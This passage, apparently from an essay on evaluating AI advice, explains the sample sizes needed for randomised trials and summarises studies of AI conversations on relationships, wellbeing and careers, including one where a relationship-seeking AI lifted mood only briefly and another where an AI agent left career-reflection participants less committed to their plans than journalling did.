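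Nobody can know how one person's life would have gone with different advice, but random assignment makes it possible to compare averages. It takes many people, though. Suppose that a year later 60% of those without advice are content with what they decided, and that good advice raises this to 65%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual standard, each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 0.05²

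or about 1,470 people. A columnist who answered one letter a week would need 28 years to advise that many. A chatbot could do it in a day, so an AI adviser could build up an outcome record that no human sage has ever had.

Some recent trials follow people over time, but mostly for short periods. Akbulut and colleagues had 992 people discuss relationships with an AI on five consecutive days. Participants' views of how competent and useful the AI was changed mainly with repeated use, and depended less on whether it knew anything about them. The experience could also affect their stated willingness to ask other people for advice. The researchers measured these attitudes but didn't test whether anyone's relationships improved. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a longer trial, in which American college students had an AI wellbeing coach for six weeks.

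*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a month-long experiment in which some people talked to an AI that sought a relationship with them and others to one that avoided it. The relationship-seeking AI put people in a better mood at the time, but this effect faded with repetition, and their psychological and social health did not improve. Ratings of how much people liked the AI after the first conversation would therefore have favoured one that brought them no lasting benefit.

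The trial closest to advice on how to live was about careers. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes how researchers ran it first with students and then with a national online sample. Participants spent four days reflecting on their careers, either by talking to a GPT-4o agent or by writing in a journal, and the researchers contacted them again a month after the programme. Those who talked to the agent ended the programme less committed to their career plans than those who kept a journal.

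That result was measured in a randomised trial, but it doesn't show whether the conversations were good for the participants. Commitment falls both when someone is well advised and gives up a plan that never suited them, and when someone is badly advised and loses heart over a good plan. Researchers could later ask participants whether they are glad, but people who have changed career have a reason to say yes.
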